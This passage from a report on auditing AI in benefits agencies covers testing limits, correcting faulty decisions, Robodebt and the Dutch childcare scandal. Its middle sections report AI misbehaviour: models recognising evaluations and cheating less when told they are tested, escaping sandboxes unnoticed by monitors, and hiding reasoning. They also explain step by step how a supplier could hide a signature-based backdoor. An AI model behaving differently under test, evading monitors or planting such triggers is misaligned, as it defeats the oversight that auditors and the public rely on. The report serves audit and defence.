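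| Irregular claims held | 95%, or 494 | 60%, or 312 |

Seeing the label leads investigators to hold payments to 288 more honest people and to catch 182 more irregular claims. They are clearly relying on it, so the office could hardly say they judge each file independently. But hiding the label permanently would let more irregular claims through. Britain's welfare department already hides the label for benefit advances, so it could measure how often its officials disagree with the model.

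An office that wants to keep the label can ask investigators to record a first judgement before they see it. The log would then show how often the label changed their minds, and later investigation would show how often the change was right.

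## What testing a learned model cannot show

An auditor can plant 100 old files among an investigator's cases to estimate how often that investigator catches a wrong flag. Tests of a learned model work in much the same way, and they too show only how the model handles the cases in the test. Some of what remains unknown is beyond any future tool because the limits are mathematical. For the rest, researchers don't yet have a reliable method, but an audit office can reasonably expect progress.

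### Rare failures

Suppose a language model drafts a decision letter for each of the benefits office's 100,000 claims. An auditor picks 3,000 claims at random, reads the drafts and finds the correct appeal deadline in every one. If the model gets the deadline wrong in a share p of all letters, the chance of 3,000 clean drafts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. In general, n random tests without a failure give this upper bound:

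highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln(0.05). After 3,000 clean tests, the office could still be sending up to about 100 letters a year with a wrong deadline. To lower that bound to one letter a year, the auditor would need 300,000 clean tests, three years' worth of claims.

The bound holds only if live cases resemble the test cases. Suppose 15 of the 3,000 test claims came from people with several short jobs. A large employer then switches to short contracts, and such people make 5,000 of next year's claims. Even if the system passed all 15 tests, its failure rate for this group could still be as high as 18%, which would mean about 900 wrong letters. The tests must also be independent. If an auditor produces 3,000 test claims by changing the names in 30 old files, the result is closer to 30 tests than to 3,000.

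Auditors will probably find more faults if they test many unusual claims or have another model write difficult ones. But if they find none, they can't calculate a bound on the model's failure rate, because they didn't draw the cases at random from the claims the office receives.

For a very small model, an auditor can avoid this problem by testing every combination of inputs. Each line of the five-line points score described earlier either applies or doesn't, so there are at most 32 combinations, and one person could check them all in an afternoon. A model with 22 inputs, each with only ten possible values, has 10²² combinations, which is too many to test. An agency can also avoid relying on the model for a critical detail such as the appeal deadline. An ordinary program can calculate the deadline from the statute and insert it into each letter, and the auditor can check that program against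 the law.

### Hidden triggers

Random tests are much weaker against a fault hidden on purpose. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a rare input that makes a model behave in a way ordinary testing doesn't reveal. If the trigger is a particular 40-bit pattern in a claim, 3,000 random tests have about one chance in 370 million of hitting it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no efficient tool can find the trigger. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. It then sells this service to applicants.

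Their method for hiding such a trigger in any model uses digital signatures, in which a secret key produces a signature that anyone can check but nobody else can forge. Applied to the benefits office, it would work roughly like this:

1. The supplier trains a normal scoring model and creates a secret key.
2. It adds a check that reads the least important digits of a claim as a short message followed by a signature.
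3. If the signature is valid, the program returns whatever score the supplier wants. Otherwise it returns the normal score.

An auditor with black-box access can't find even one claim on which the altered model differs from the original, because that would require forging a digital signature. Even after seeing some triggered claims, the auditor couldn't make new ones.

The trick requires an input large enough to hold a signature, and one common type of signature takes 512 bits. If a claimant could freely choose two digits in each of the model's 22 inputs, those digits would hold only about 146 bits. A model that reads documents offers far more space, since a one-megabyte scan has eight million bits. The supplier could still use a shorter code in the 22-input model, but an auditor who read the model file might well notice it.

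Goldwasser and colleagues also hid triggers from auditors who have the complete model and the training data. The supplier follows the agreed training procedure, except that it draws the initial random numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. A small change to the input along that direction reverses the model's answer. To tell this distribution from the agreed one, an auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe, but have not proved, no efficient program can solve.

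Goldwasser and colleagues conclude from these results that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. This is sound advice, but the white-box proofs cover only two simple training methods, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, and not the way companies normally train large language models. For those models, auditors have neither a proof that backdoors are undetectable nor a method guaranteed to find them.

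### When reconstruction is possible

A supplier's employee, or an outsider who tampers with the data, may have less control over training than the supplier in these proofs. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can plant the trigger only through the labels of training examples, for instance by marking every past claim that contains a certain pattern as correct.

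Kaneko's central proof shows that if a training procedure can teach a model the trigger from, say, 500 labelled examples, an auditor with white-box access and as many examples can run the same procedure to learn the trigger too. If the trigger is too complicated for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found that a defender with enough examples could reconstruct every trigger that worked for the attacker.

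The examples are hard to get. Claimants who paid for a hidden pattern won't report it, and access to the weights doesn't supply a list of triggered claims. An auditor might collect some examples after an investigation has exposed the scheme, when reconstruction would help find others who used the scheme. Kaneko also excludes triggers that a supplier writes directly into the weights or hides in the random numbers, which other researchers have shown to be possible.

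### Removing a trigger without finding it

An agency doesn't need to find a trigger if it can stop the trigger from working. More training on clean data may not do this, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based trigger can survive it. Adding random noise to the input can help because it destroys a signature in the last digits. The benefits office could get a similar effect by rounding incomes to the nearest 10 euros before it scores a claim. But a supplier who knows about the rounding could hide the signature in more significant digits, and enough noise to prevent that may make the scores useless.

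*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), a later paper by Goldwasser and other colleagues, shows that a user can sometimes remove every effect of a trigger without detecting it. The method requires the correct answers to follow a simple pattern. Suppose the correct answer for two inputs a and b is always 2a + 3b, and someone has submitted the triggered input (4, 5), for which the correct answer is 23. The user adds random numbers, say (7, 1), to that input, asks the model about (11, 6) and gets 40. The user then asks about (7, 1), gets 17, and subtracts it from 40 to get 23, so the model never receives the triggered input. The person who built the trigger can't predict which inputs the model will receive, and the user can repeat the calculation with other random numbers in case one query goes wrong.

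Whether a benefit claim contains a false statement doesn't follow a formula like this. If an agency's problem did follow one, the agency would probably be better off writing the formula down. A simpler defence for the office would be to train its own scoring model on the 60,000 past claims it has, using its own random numbers and an ordinary computer. This would remove a trigger hidden in the supplier's random numbers or weights, but not one planted in the data. No public agency could do this with a rented language model, because repeating the training would cost far too much.

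### Secret loyalties

Hidden triggers matter more in government when they benefit the supplier or an official rather than a loan applicant. An agency might ask a language model to compare bids from several software companies, one of which built the model. A minister's office might use a model to sort complaints from the public, including complaints about the minister. A model with a secret loyalty would favor the company or the minister while appearing neutral.

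If a model's loyalty to its maker operates all the time, an auditor can measure it. The auditor takes 500 old tenders in which the maker submitted a bid and runs each one twice, the second time with another company's name on that bid. If the bid wins 200 times under the maker's name and 150 times under the other, the name alone accounts for 50 of the wins. The test can miss the loyalty if the model can still identify the maker's bid from its style or products. It will almost certainly miss a loyalty that operates only when a secret phrase appears.

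An official who wants to rig a model's decisions can add a sentence to the standing instructions sent with every request, which is easier than altering the model's weights. An auditor can find that sentence if the agency stores the full prompt and a second writer holds a copy. To guard against a loyalty built into the weights, the agency could run a second model from an unrelated supplier on the same cases and send disagreements to an official. The two models would disagree for many innocent reasons, but anyone who wanted to rig a decision would have to corrupt both in the same direction. Neither measure proves that the model has no hidden loyalty.

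### Suppliers that recognise an audit

A supplier can also leave the fault active in ordinary use and hide it only from auditors. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, whose software recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. The supplier of an AI system can similarly program it to recognise an auditor's queries and answer them differently. As described earlier, the supplier may need to change only a couple of answers out of 400.

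In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang set a formal standard for audits that hold up even if the supplier switches models afterwards. They assume that the auditor knows what type of model the supplier uses. An audit is manipulation-proof if every model of that type consistent with the recorded answers has nearly the same value on the fairness measure. The supplier then can't switch to another model of that type with a significantly different value without contradicting an answer it has already given.

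Testing works well for simple rules. Suppose the auditor knows that the rule is "flag anyone with at least k jobs", with k between 1 and 16. Four queries that each halve the range are enough to find k, because only one rule of this type fits all four answers.

*Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) proves that if a model can fit any set of answers, no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling for estimating measures such as the gap between two groups' flag rates. If an auditor tests such a model on 400 of 100,000 claims, the supplier can still make it give any answers on the other 99,600. Large learned models come close to this level of flexibility, so a black-box audit of one can't rely on well-chosen queries alone.

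The proof doesn't rule out other evidence, such as the published fingerprints and sealed logs described earlier. If these commit the supplier to one model, the usual bounds for random sampling apply to that model, however flexible it is. But a fingerprint can't prevent the committed model from reacting to signs of a test.

### Evaluation awareness

Current language models often recognise when they are being tested. This ability, called evaluation awareness, can arise without anyone deliberately building it in. A scoring model with 22 numerical inputs cannot do this, so the problem affects only the office's language models and agents.

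The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

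Researchers found these remarks because they could read the models' reasoning. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, describes reading this text as a primary method for detecting evaluation awareness, and expects more capable models to be better at concealing it. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The study doesn't show how often models leave things out without an instruction.

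In another AISI test, models tried to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unnamed newer model. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

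AISI had expected some of this. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how models might become harder to audit. Some of the changes came faster than the institute anticipated, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the December figures. The trend extends to Chinese models, which went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

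### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% doesn't mean that 96% of the results are wrong. Anthropic has a stricter measure for its own audits. Researchers read the model's internal activity and count a transcript only if test awareness appears connected to a concrete choice. By this measure, the figure for Mythos 5.2 was 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about how these choices changed. Without knowing the size and direction of the effect, readers can't correct the audit results for it.

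A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs without the line to 7% with it, so an auditor who announced the test this way would have reported about a fifth of the rate found without it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher, who writes under a pseudonym, spent only a couple of days on this and calls the findings tentative.

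OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Giving it the correct objective and giving it a wrong one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. So a model that wrongly guesses a test's purpose may fail the test but behave acceptably in real use.

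Together, these studies mean that an auditor can't fix the problem by subtracting a standard amount from every score, and has to compare test results with live behaviour instead. Suppose the benefits office's agent looks up the wrong person's records in 10 of 500 test runs, and the same fault appears in the logs of 30 of 500 randomly chosen live sessions. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 500 such comparisons, so the test has understated the risk.

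Summarising a claim file is a single-step task in which the office's language model has no input except the text it receives. If an auditor replays a real request unchanged, including the date and the standing instructions, nothing in that text distinguishes the replay from the original. Evaluation awareness is therefore no obstacle in principle to auditing the summaries.

Agents are harder to test because they act over many steps, and a test has to supply a believable response to each one. The hardest situations to test are those that almost never occur at work, such as an instruction to destroy evidence, because an auditor has few or no real examples to replay and invented ones may look invented. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that an earlier model's awareness of tests rose sharply in such scenarios,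 including ones about resisting shutdown. AISI distinguishes ordinary tests, which measure what a model can do, from tests for misbehaviour, which have to establish what it would do given the opportunity. Better simulations should narrow the gap between tests and real use, but nobody can yet say how much they have narrowed it.

### Looking inside the model

A model's answers may mislead an auditor, but the values it computes internally might still reveal what it is doing. Interpretability research tries to read those values, and it has already found things that written reasoning left out. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, interpretability tools indicated that an earlier model suspected it was being tested but did not write this down.

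Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors can find a hidden objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it had learned that reward models (programs that grade answers during training) score too highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams then investigated without knowing what was wrong:

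| Team's access | Found the hidden objective |
|---|---|
| Model weights and training data | Three teams out of three |
| Conversations through the normal interface only | None out of one |

The successful teams searched the training data, probed the model's behaviour and used interpretability tools. All three had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which was decisive. The AuditBench results described earlier suggest it may have been the data, since tools for looking inside the model did no better there than asking it good questions. AuditBench also found that tools that worked well when researchers tested them separately often failed to help the investigator. How a model had acquired its hidden behaviour also strongly affected how hard that behaviour was to discover.

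The best AuditBench tool succeeded in 58% of attempts. Suppose an auditor believes that one in 100 models of a certain type has a hidden behaviour, uses this tool on one of them and finds nothing. Even if the tool never raises a false alarm, the chance that this model has a hidden behaviour falls only from 1% to about 0.4%. The real reduction may be smaller, because the 58% comes from behaviours that researchers planted, and nobody knows how similar accidental or malicious ones would be. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says interpretability can show that a model is misaligned, but "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

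The leading research teams have lowered their ambitions accordingly. Anthropic's team had aimed to explain fully how a network works by breaking it into understandable components and describing how they interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes internal monitoring more urgent. Another is the need to find out why models misbehaved in real incidents, some of which involved attempts to cover up forbidden actions. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar turn away from complete reverse-engineering.

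Translating internal activity into ordinary language has gone better. Anthropic has trained Claude to turn its own internal values into readable text, and the company uses monitors built on such tools in its live services. Lindsey doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. An auditor can use a translation as a lead and then look for the behaviour it describes. If a translation from the office's summarising model contained the phrase "applicant is foreign, be brief", the auditor could measure whether summaries for people born abroad are shorter and leave out more documents.

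This limit may be temporary, unlike the one on undetectable triggers, because no theorem rules out a complete explanation of how an ordinary language model works. But an audit office that has to sign a report this year can't treat a clean examination of a model's internals as proof that the model has no hidden objective.

### Change after the audit

An audit describes a model as it was when the auditor tested it. The supplier may replace the model a month later. Even if the weights stay the same, the office may change the standing instructions, a filter or the documents the search tool retrieves. The auditor's fingerprint should therefore cover all of these. If the office rents the model and can't take a fingerprint of its weights, it can send 50 fixed requests every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. Rounding will cause some differences, but a sudden change in many answers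 suggests that the supplier has altered something.

Drift is a change in the cases a model receives. Suppose 10,000 of the office's 100,000 claimants have several short jobs, and the model flags 10% of them and 1.1% of everyone else, or about 2,000 claims a year. If the number of people with several short jobs doubles while the total stays the same, the unchanged model will flag about 2,900 claims, and investigators who can handle 2,000 will fall behind. The office would notice this quickly, since weekly flags would rise from about 38 to 55.

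Other drift is very hard to detect. Suppose a new form of fraud adds 440 irregular claims a year, and the model misses every one. The number of flags and the share that investigators confirm would stay the same. Only random checks of unflagged claims could reveal the change. In a sample of 2,000, the office would expect to find 29 irregular claims instead of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would need several years of such samples, or a much larger one, to be confident that the model had become worse.

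An audit can stop being relevant as soon as a system is put to a new use. An auditor may have found the benefits model good enough to pick claims for a document check. If managers then use the same scores to choose whose home to visit, the number of wrong flags stays the same but each one does more harm. For an agent, a single new permission can be enough of a change. An agent that could only read the wage register poses different risks once it can also stop a payment, and earlier tests contain no examples of it stopping one.

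The Institute for Security and Technology argues that testing before release can't be the main way to control advanced models, and wants more emphasis on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. For a government audit, repeated authorisation could start with a report that states when its findings expire. The findings might apply only while the office uses version 3 of the model, with a threshold of 0.83, to select new claims for document checks, and while people with several short jobs make up less than 15% of claimants. If that share reached 15%, the office would have to test the model again on current claims before continuing to cite the audit.

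## Stopping a system and correcting past decisions

An audit report on a benefits model may expire when, for example, people with several short jobs reach 15% of claimants. The report is useful only if someone at the benefits office has the authority to switch the model off that day. American agencies must stop any high-impact use that breaks the rules, but that duty covers only future use. The office also has to find the people the model has already harmed and correct their cases.

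### Deciding in advance who can stop the model

The office should name one official who can suspend the model, and a deputy for when that person is away. Neither should run the fraud team, since a suspension would make that team's results look worse. The model flags about 38 people a week, so if the decision has to wait a month for a committee, the model will flag about 165 more.

The official also needs thresholds that the office set before anything went wrong. For example, the office could suspend the model after any of these events:

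- 60 or more flags in one week
- fewer than 80 irregular claims among the last 200 completed investigations, when about 104 is normal
- one payment stopped without an official's review

If claims arrive evenly, chance alone would produce a week with 60 flags about once in 24 years. The official can therefore act on that number without first proving what caused it.

The usual objection to suspending a system is that it harms the people who depend on it, but the strength of this objection depends on what the system does. The benefits model finds about 20 irregular claims a week. If investigators picked 38 claims at random each week instead, they would find fewer than one, so over six weeks the office would pay about 115 more irregular claims. That would cost public money, but claimants would still get their benefits. Switching off the Dutch program that calculates allowances for 5.7 million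 households would be far worse, because many of them could not pay their rent.

An office can avoid most of this harm if it can suspend parts of a system separately. It could stop all holds, refusals and debt demands but keep paying each household the last amount it knows to be correct. Some households would then receive too much, and a sudden demand for repayment could hurt them as badly as a missed payment. The office should therefore decide beforehand which overpayments it will write off.

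Stopping a system also requires staff who can still do the work by hand. Amsterdam could shelve Smart Check easily because caseworkers had selected applications before the pilot and could do so again. An office that has used a model for ten years may have nobody left who knows how, so it should practise the manual process for a few days each year.

### Reopening six weeks of decisions

Suppose the office installs version 3.2 of its model on 2 March 2026. The new version counts a job twice if the employer corrects its wage report, which creates a false mismatch with the claimant's form. An investigator notices the pattern, and the office suspends the model after six weeks. By then the model has scored about 11,500 claims and flagged 230 of them.

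Because each decision record names the model version, the office can list those 230 people the same afternoon. The records also say what happened to each of them:

| What happened after the flag | People | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| An investigator closed the case without contacting the claimant | 5 | Mark the flag as unreliable |
| The office held the payment, then found the claim correct | 105 | Apologise; pay interest and costs such as loan charges |
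| The office is still holding the payment | 30 | Pay now, unless other evidence justifies the hold |
| The office reduced or refused the benefit | 90 | A different official decides again without seeing the score |

The last group needs a new decision, though the result may stay the same. If a payslip proves that a claimant understated her income, it is still valid evidence even though the flag was faulty. If the investigator relied only on the mismatch, the office should restore the benefit and pay the arrears.

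The office can also run all 11,500 stored inputs through a repaired version to find out which flags the fault caused. It should pay the 30 people whose money it still holds without waiting for the results. It must then remove the false flags from the next version's training data and tell any other body that received them that they were false. Otherwise a municipality may keep treating someone as a suspect after the office has cleared her.

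Without version numbers, the office would have to reopen the whole year's 2,000 flags. At an hour per file, that would take one person about 14 months, compared with less than seven weeks for 230 files. About 1,770 people would also get a worrying letter about a fault that never affected them. An installation date could narrow the search, but not if the supplier had introduced the new version on some servers before others.

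The letter to each affected person should explain what went wrong, what the office has done about it and how to object. Nobody should have to apply for money that the office already knows it owes. The office should also publicly accept or reject each of the auditor's findings, and give a date and a responsible official for each repair. The auditor then has to check the repairs, because agencies can accept recommendations and leave them undone for years. Most of the agencies that GAO advised on their AI inventories had done this.

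### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for more than four years despite objections from lawyers, tribunals and academics. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, used it to reclaim supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11. People on benefits had declared their income for each fortnight, while the tax office held totals for much longer periods. Unless the person supplied other figures, the software divided the total evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income in each one.

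In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 in that fortnight. A student has no income for 13 fortnights, claims the benefit and correctly declares zero. She then finds a job, leaves the benefit and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software applies that average to the fortnights when she was on the benefit and calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each. She receives a demand for A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

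Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose income is steady. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation that a correct result was unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. According to ANU Reporter, he thought "they can't possibly have done that" when he warned about averaging in 2017.

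| Year | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, doubted that averaging was lawful | In 2015 a DHS official told DSS staff that the new system would not involve averaging |
| 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme | A senior DSS official withheld the 2014 advice and gave misleading answers |
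| 2016–2019 | Tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases | The department went on using it for other people |
| 2018 | The head of DHS raised concerns about legality with the department's chief lawyer | The scheme continued until November 2019 |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) describes how officials misled the Ombudsman. Serena Wilson of DSS left the 2014 legal advice out of the first reply. In the second, she claimed that DHS had since changed how it would use averaging, that DSS therefore no longer thought a new law was necessary, and that the old advice concerned a different proposal. The commission found that she knew all three statements were misleading. It judged that she and Mark Withnell, the DHS official who had misled DSS in 2015, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared four other people. It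 did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use the admissions they had made to the commission.

The department chose which documents to give the Ombudsman, who could only make recommendations. Staff of the Dutch intelligence supervisor can search an agency's files themselves. An auditor who cannot search files can at least ask for a complete list of legal advice on a system, signed by an official who is liable if the list is false.

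Each tribunal ruling helped the person who had appealed but didn't oblige the department to reopen anyone else's debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite many such rulings and several inquiries by oversight bodies. A rule requiring a review of all similar debts after the department lost, say, three appeals on the same ground could have ended the scheme much sooner.

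In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, began work in 2022. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses (Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that it had no legal basis (IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). She recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and creating a body to audit such decisions (Information Age). A later review by the public service commission found that 12 officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times (SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over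 robodebt, taskforce finds*).

The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Some of them took their own lives. In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement of more than A$1.8 billion, mostly refunds and cancelled debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that about A$112 million in compensation was distributed in 2022. The claimants' lawyers appealed the settlement in 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia (2026) set aside its earlier orders and approved a new settlement.

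The New Daily (2026) reports that the new settlement adds A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, and brings the scheme's cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. People had to register by 6 March 2026 to receive any of the compensation, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). People who had moved house or were afraid to open another letter about Robodebt could easily have missed that date.

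The method was division, so anyone with the student's payslips could have refuted her debt within minutes, without access to a model's weights. The scheme lasted because officials concealed the legal advice and nobody who knew of the problem had both the power and the will to stop it. Better tools for explaining learned models would not prevent another case like this.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

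In the Netherlands, the authorities found it much harder to identify the people they had harmed. The Dutch tax administration paid childcare benefit in advance and checked it later. A parent who could not prove paying her own small share of the costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud. A machine-learning model that used nationality helped them choose which applications to check. Officials and courts also applied the repayment rule far too harshly, so removing the model would not have been enough.

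In 2014 the Dutch tax administration stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. The national ombudsman recommended compensation in 2017, but the first families received it only at the end of 2019. After a parliamentary inquiry at the end of 2020, the government promised 30,000 euros to every parent it recognised as a victim. It resigned in January 2021.

The compensation office had to find three groups: parents from the agency investigations, parents who had lost a whole year's benefit over a minor mistake, and parents whom officials had wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence and then refused a payment plan. Later schemes added their children and former partners. No complete list of victims existed, so parents had to come forward. About 70,000 did, and by 2025 the office had recognised roughly 40,000 of them. Many who had lost more than 30,000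 euros were still waiting for a decision on their losses above that amount, more than ten years after the first families lost their benefits.

Missing and scattered records caused much of the delay. Parents who asked for their files in 2019 got pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out, and staff had to assemble complete files from several computer systems. The tax administration also kept a list of about 270,000 people flagged for possible fraud. Investigators could not always establish why a person was on it or what harm had followed.

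The flat payment was a reasonable answer to this, because it let the office pay many parents before reconstructing their cases. But a parent who had repaid 2,000 euros received the same sum as one who had lost her home. With a decision record for each demand, the office could have calculated most of the direct losses and written to the parents first. Even with good records, it would not have known who had lost a job or a marriage because of the debt, so it would still have had to talk to each family.

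### What European regulators can order

Under the EU AI Act, an agency that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority. A supplier that learns its system violates the Act must repair, disable, withdraw or recall it. The supplier must also report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days.

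If the authority itself finds that such a system breaks the Act, it can order the supplier to correct or withdraw it within 15 working days at most, and can ban or restrict the system if the supplier does nothing. It can also demand changes to a system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. For the benefits office's existing model, most of this does not apply until August 2030.

All these powers apply only to the system and do not change decisions it has already influenced. Anyone may complain to the authority, but the Act does not let it restore a benefit or award compensation. Even if an authority ordered version 3.2 off the market within three weeks, the 90 people whose benefits the office had cut would still have to use national appeals or claim damages under data protection law.

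### The British proposals

Britain has no general AI law. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that gaps between existing laws leave some people with no redress, and that large developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) sets out what it wants instead:

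- one independent AI regulator, with powers to sanction wrongdoing, where people can raise concerns
- approval in advance for systems that pose a high risk to human rights
- a duty to say when and how AI is used in ways that significantly affect people
- stronger safeguards for automated decisions, with more than the mere presence of a human to count as real involvement

*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator could also take systems off the market. In Britain, the woman with three short jobs would then know that a score had played a part, and would have somewhere to complain. But the committee's summary lists no duty to find and reopen other decisions influenced by a faulty system, so her complaint might not help anyone else affected by it.

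The committee raised a related problem in 2021, when the government wanted to let courts overturn an unlawful measure only for the future. It warned that people already affected, including the person who brought the case, might get no remedy, WiredGov reports. Parliament gave courts this power in 2022 but dropped a requirement to use it in certain cases. A judge who overturned version 3.2 only for the future would protect next month's claimants but would not change the position of the first 230.

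The government had to answer the committee's 2026 report by 14 November. It had not done so by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which campaigners and experts asked the prime minister to act.
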